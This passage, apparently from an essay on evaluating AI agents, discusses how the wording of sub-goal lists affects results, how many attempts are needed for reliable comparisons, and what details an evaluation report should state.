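The wording of the list also matters. "Clean the data" gives the model little help, while "merge the towns that appear under two names" gives it part of the solution to one of the hardest steps. Someone who has seen only the instruction should therefore write the basic list, as Gemini 3.1 Pro did in the phone study. Testing a second list with the specific advice would show how much that advice helps.

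The evaluator also needs to run many attempts. With 100 in each condition, the 95% confidence interval for the 15-point gain runs from about 1 to 29 points, and the 5-point gap between the free model and the team could easily be due to chance. Measuring a difference to within 5 points takes about 750 attempts in each condition. The attempts should cover a range of tasks, because the sub-goal lists in the phone study helped with some types of app and hurt with others.

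Starace's three scaffolds resemble these conditions, but the models wrote their own plans, the tools differed and the token use was not equal.

A report on such a test should include the exact instructions, with any list or advice, and state whether the person or model that wrote them had seen a solution. It should name the model version, its reasoning setting, the scaffold and the tools, including any internet access. It should also give the limits on tokens, turns and time, and the number of runs that reached each limit. Vats and Golev recommend reporting results for each pairing of model and scaffold, together with the tokens used. METR, in its guidelines, asks for a written explanation of every run that fell short. Evaluators also have to state how they counted refusals and interrupted runs.
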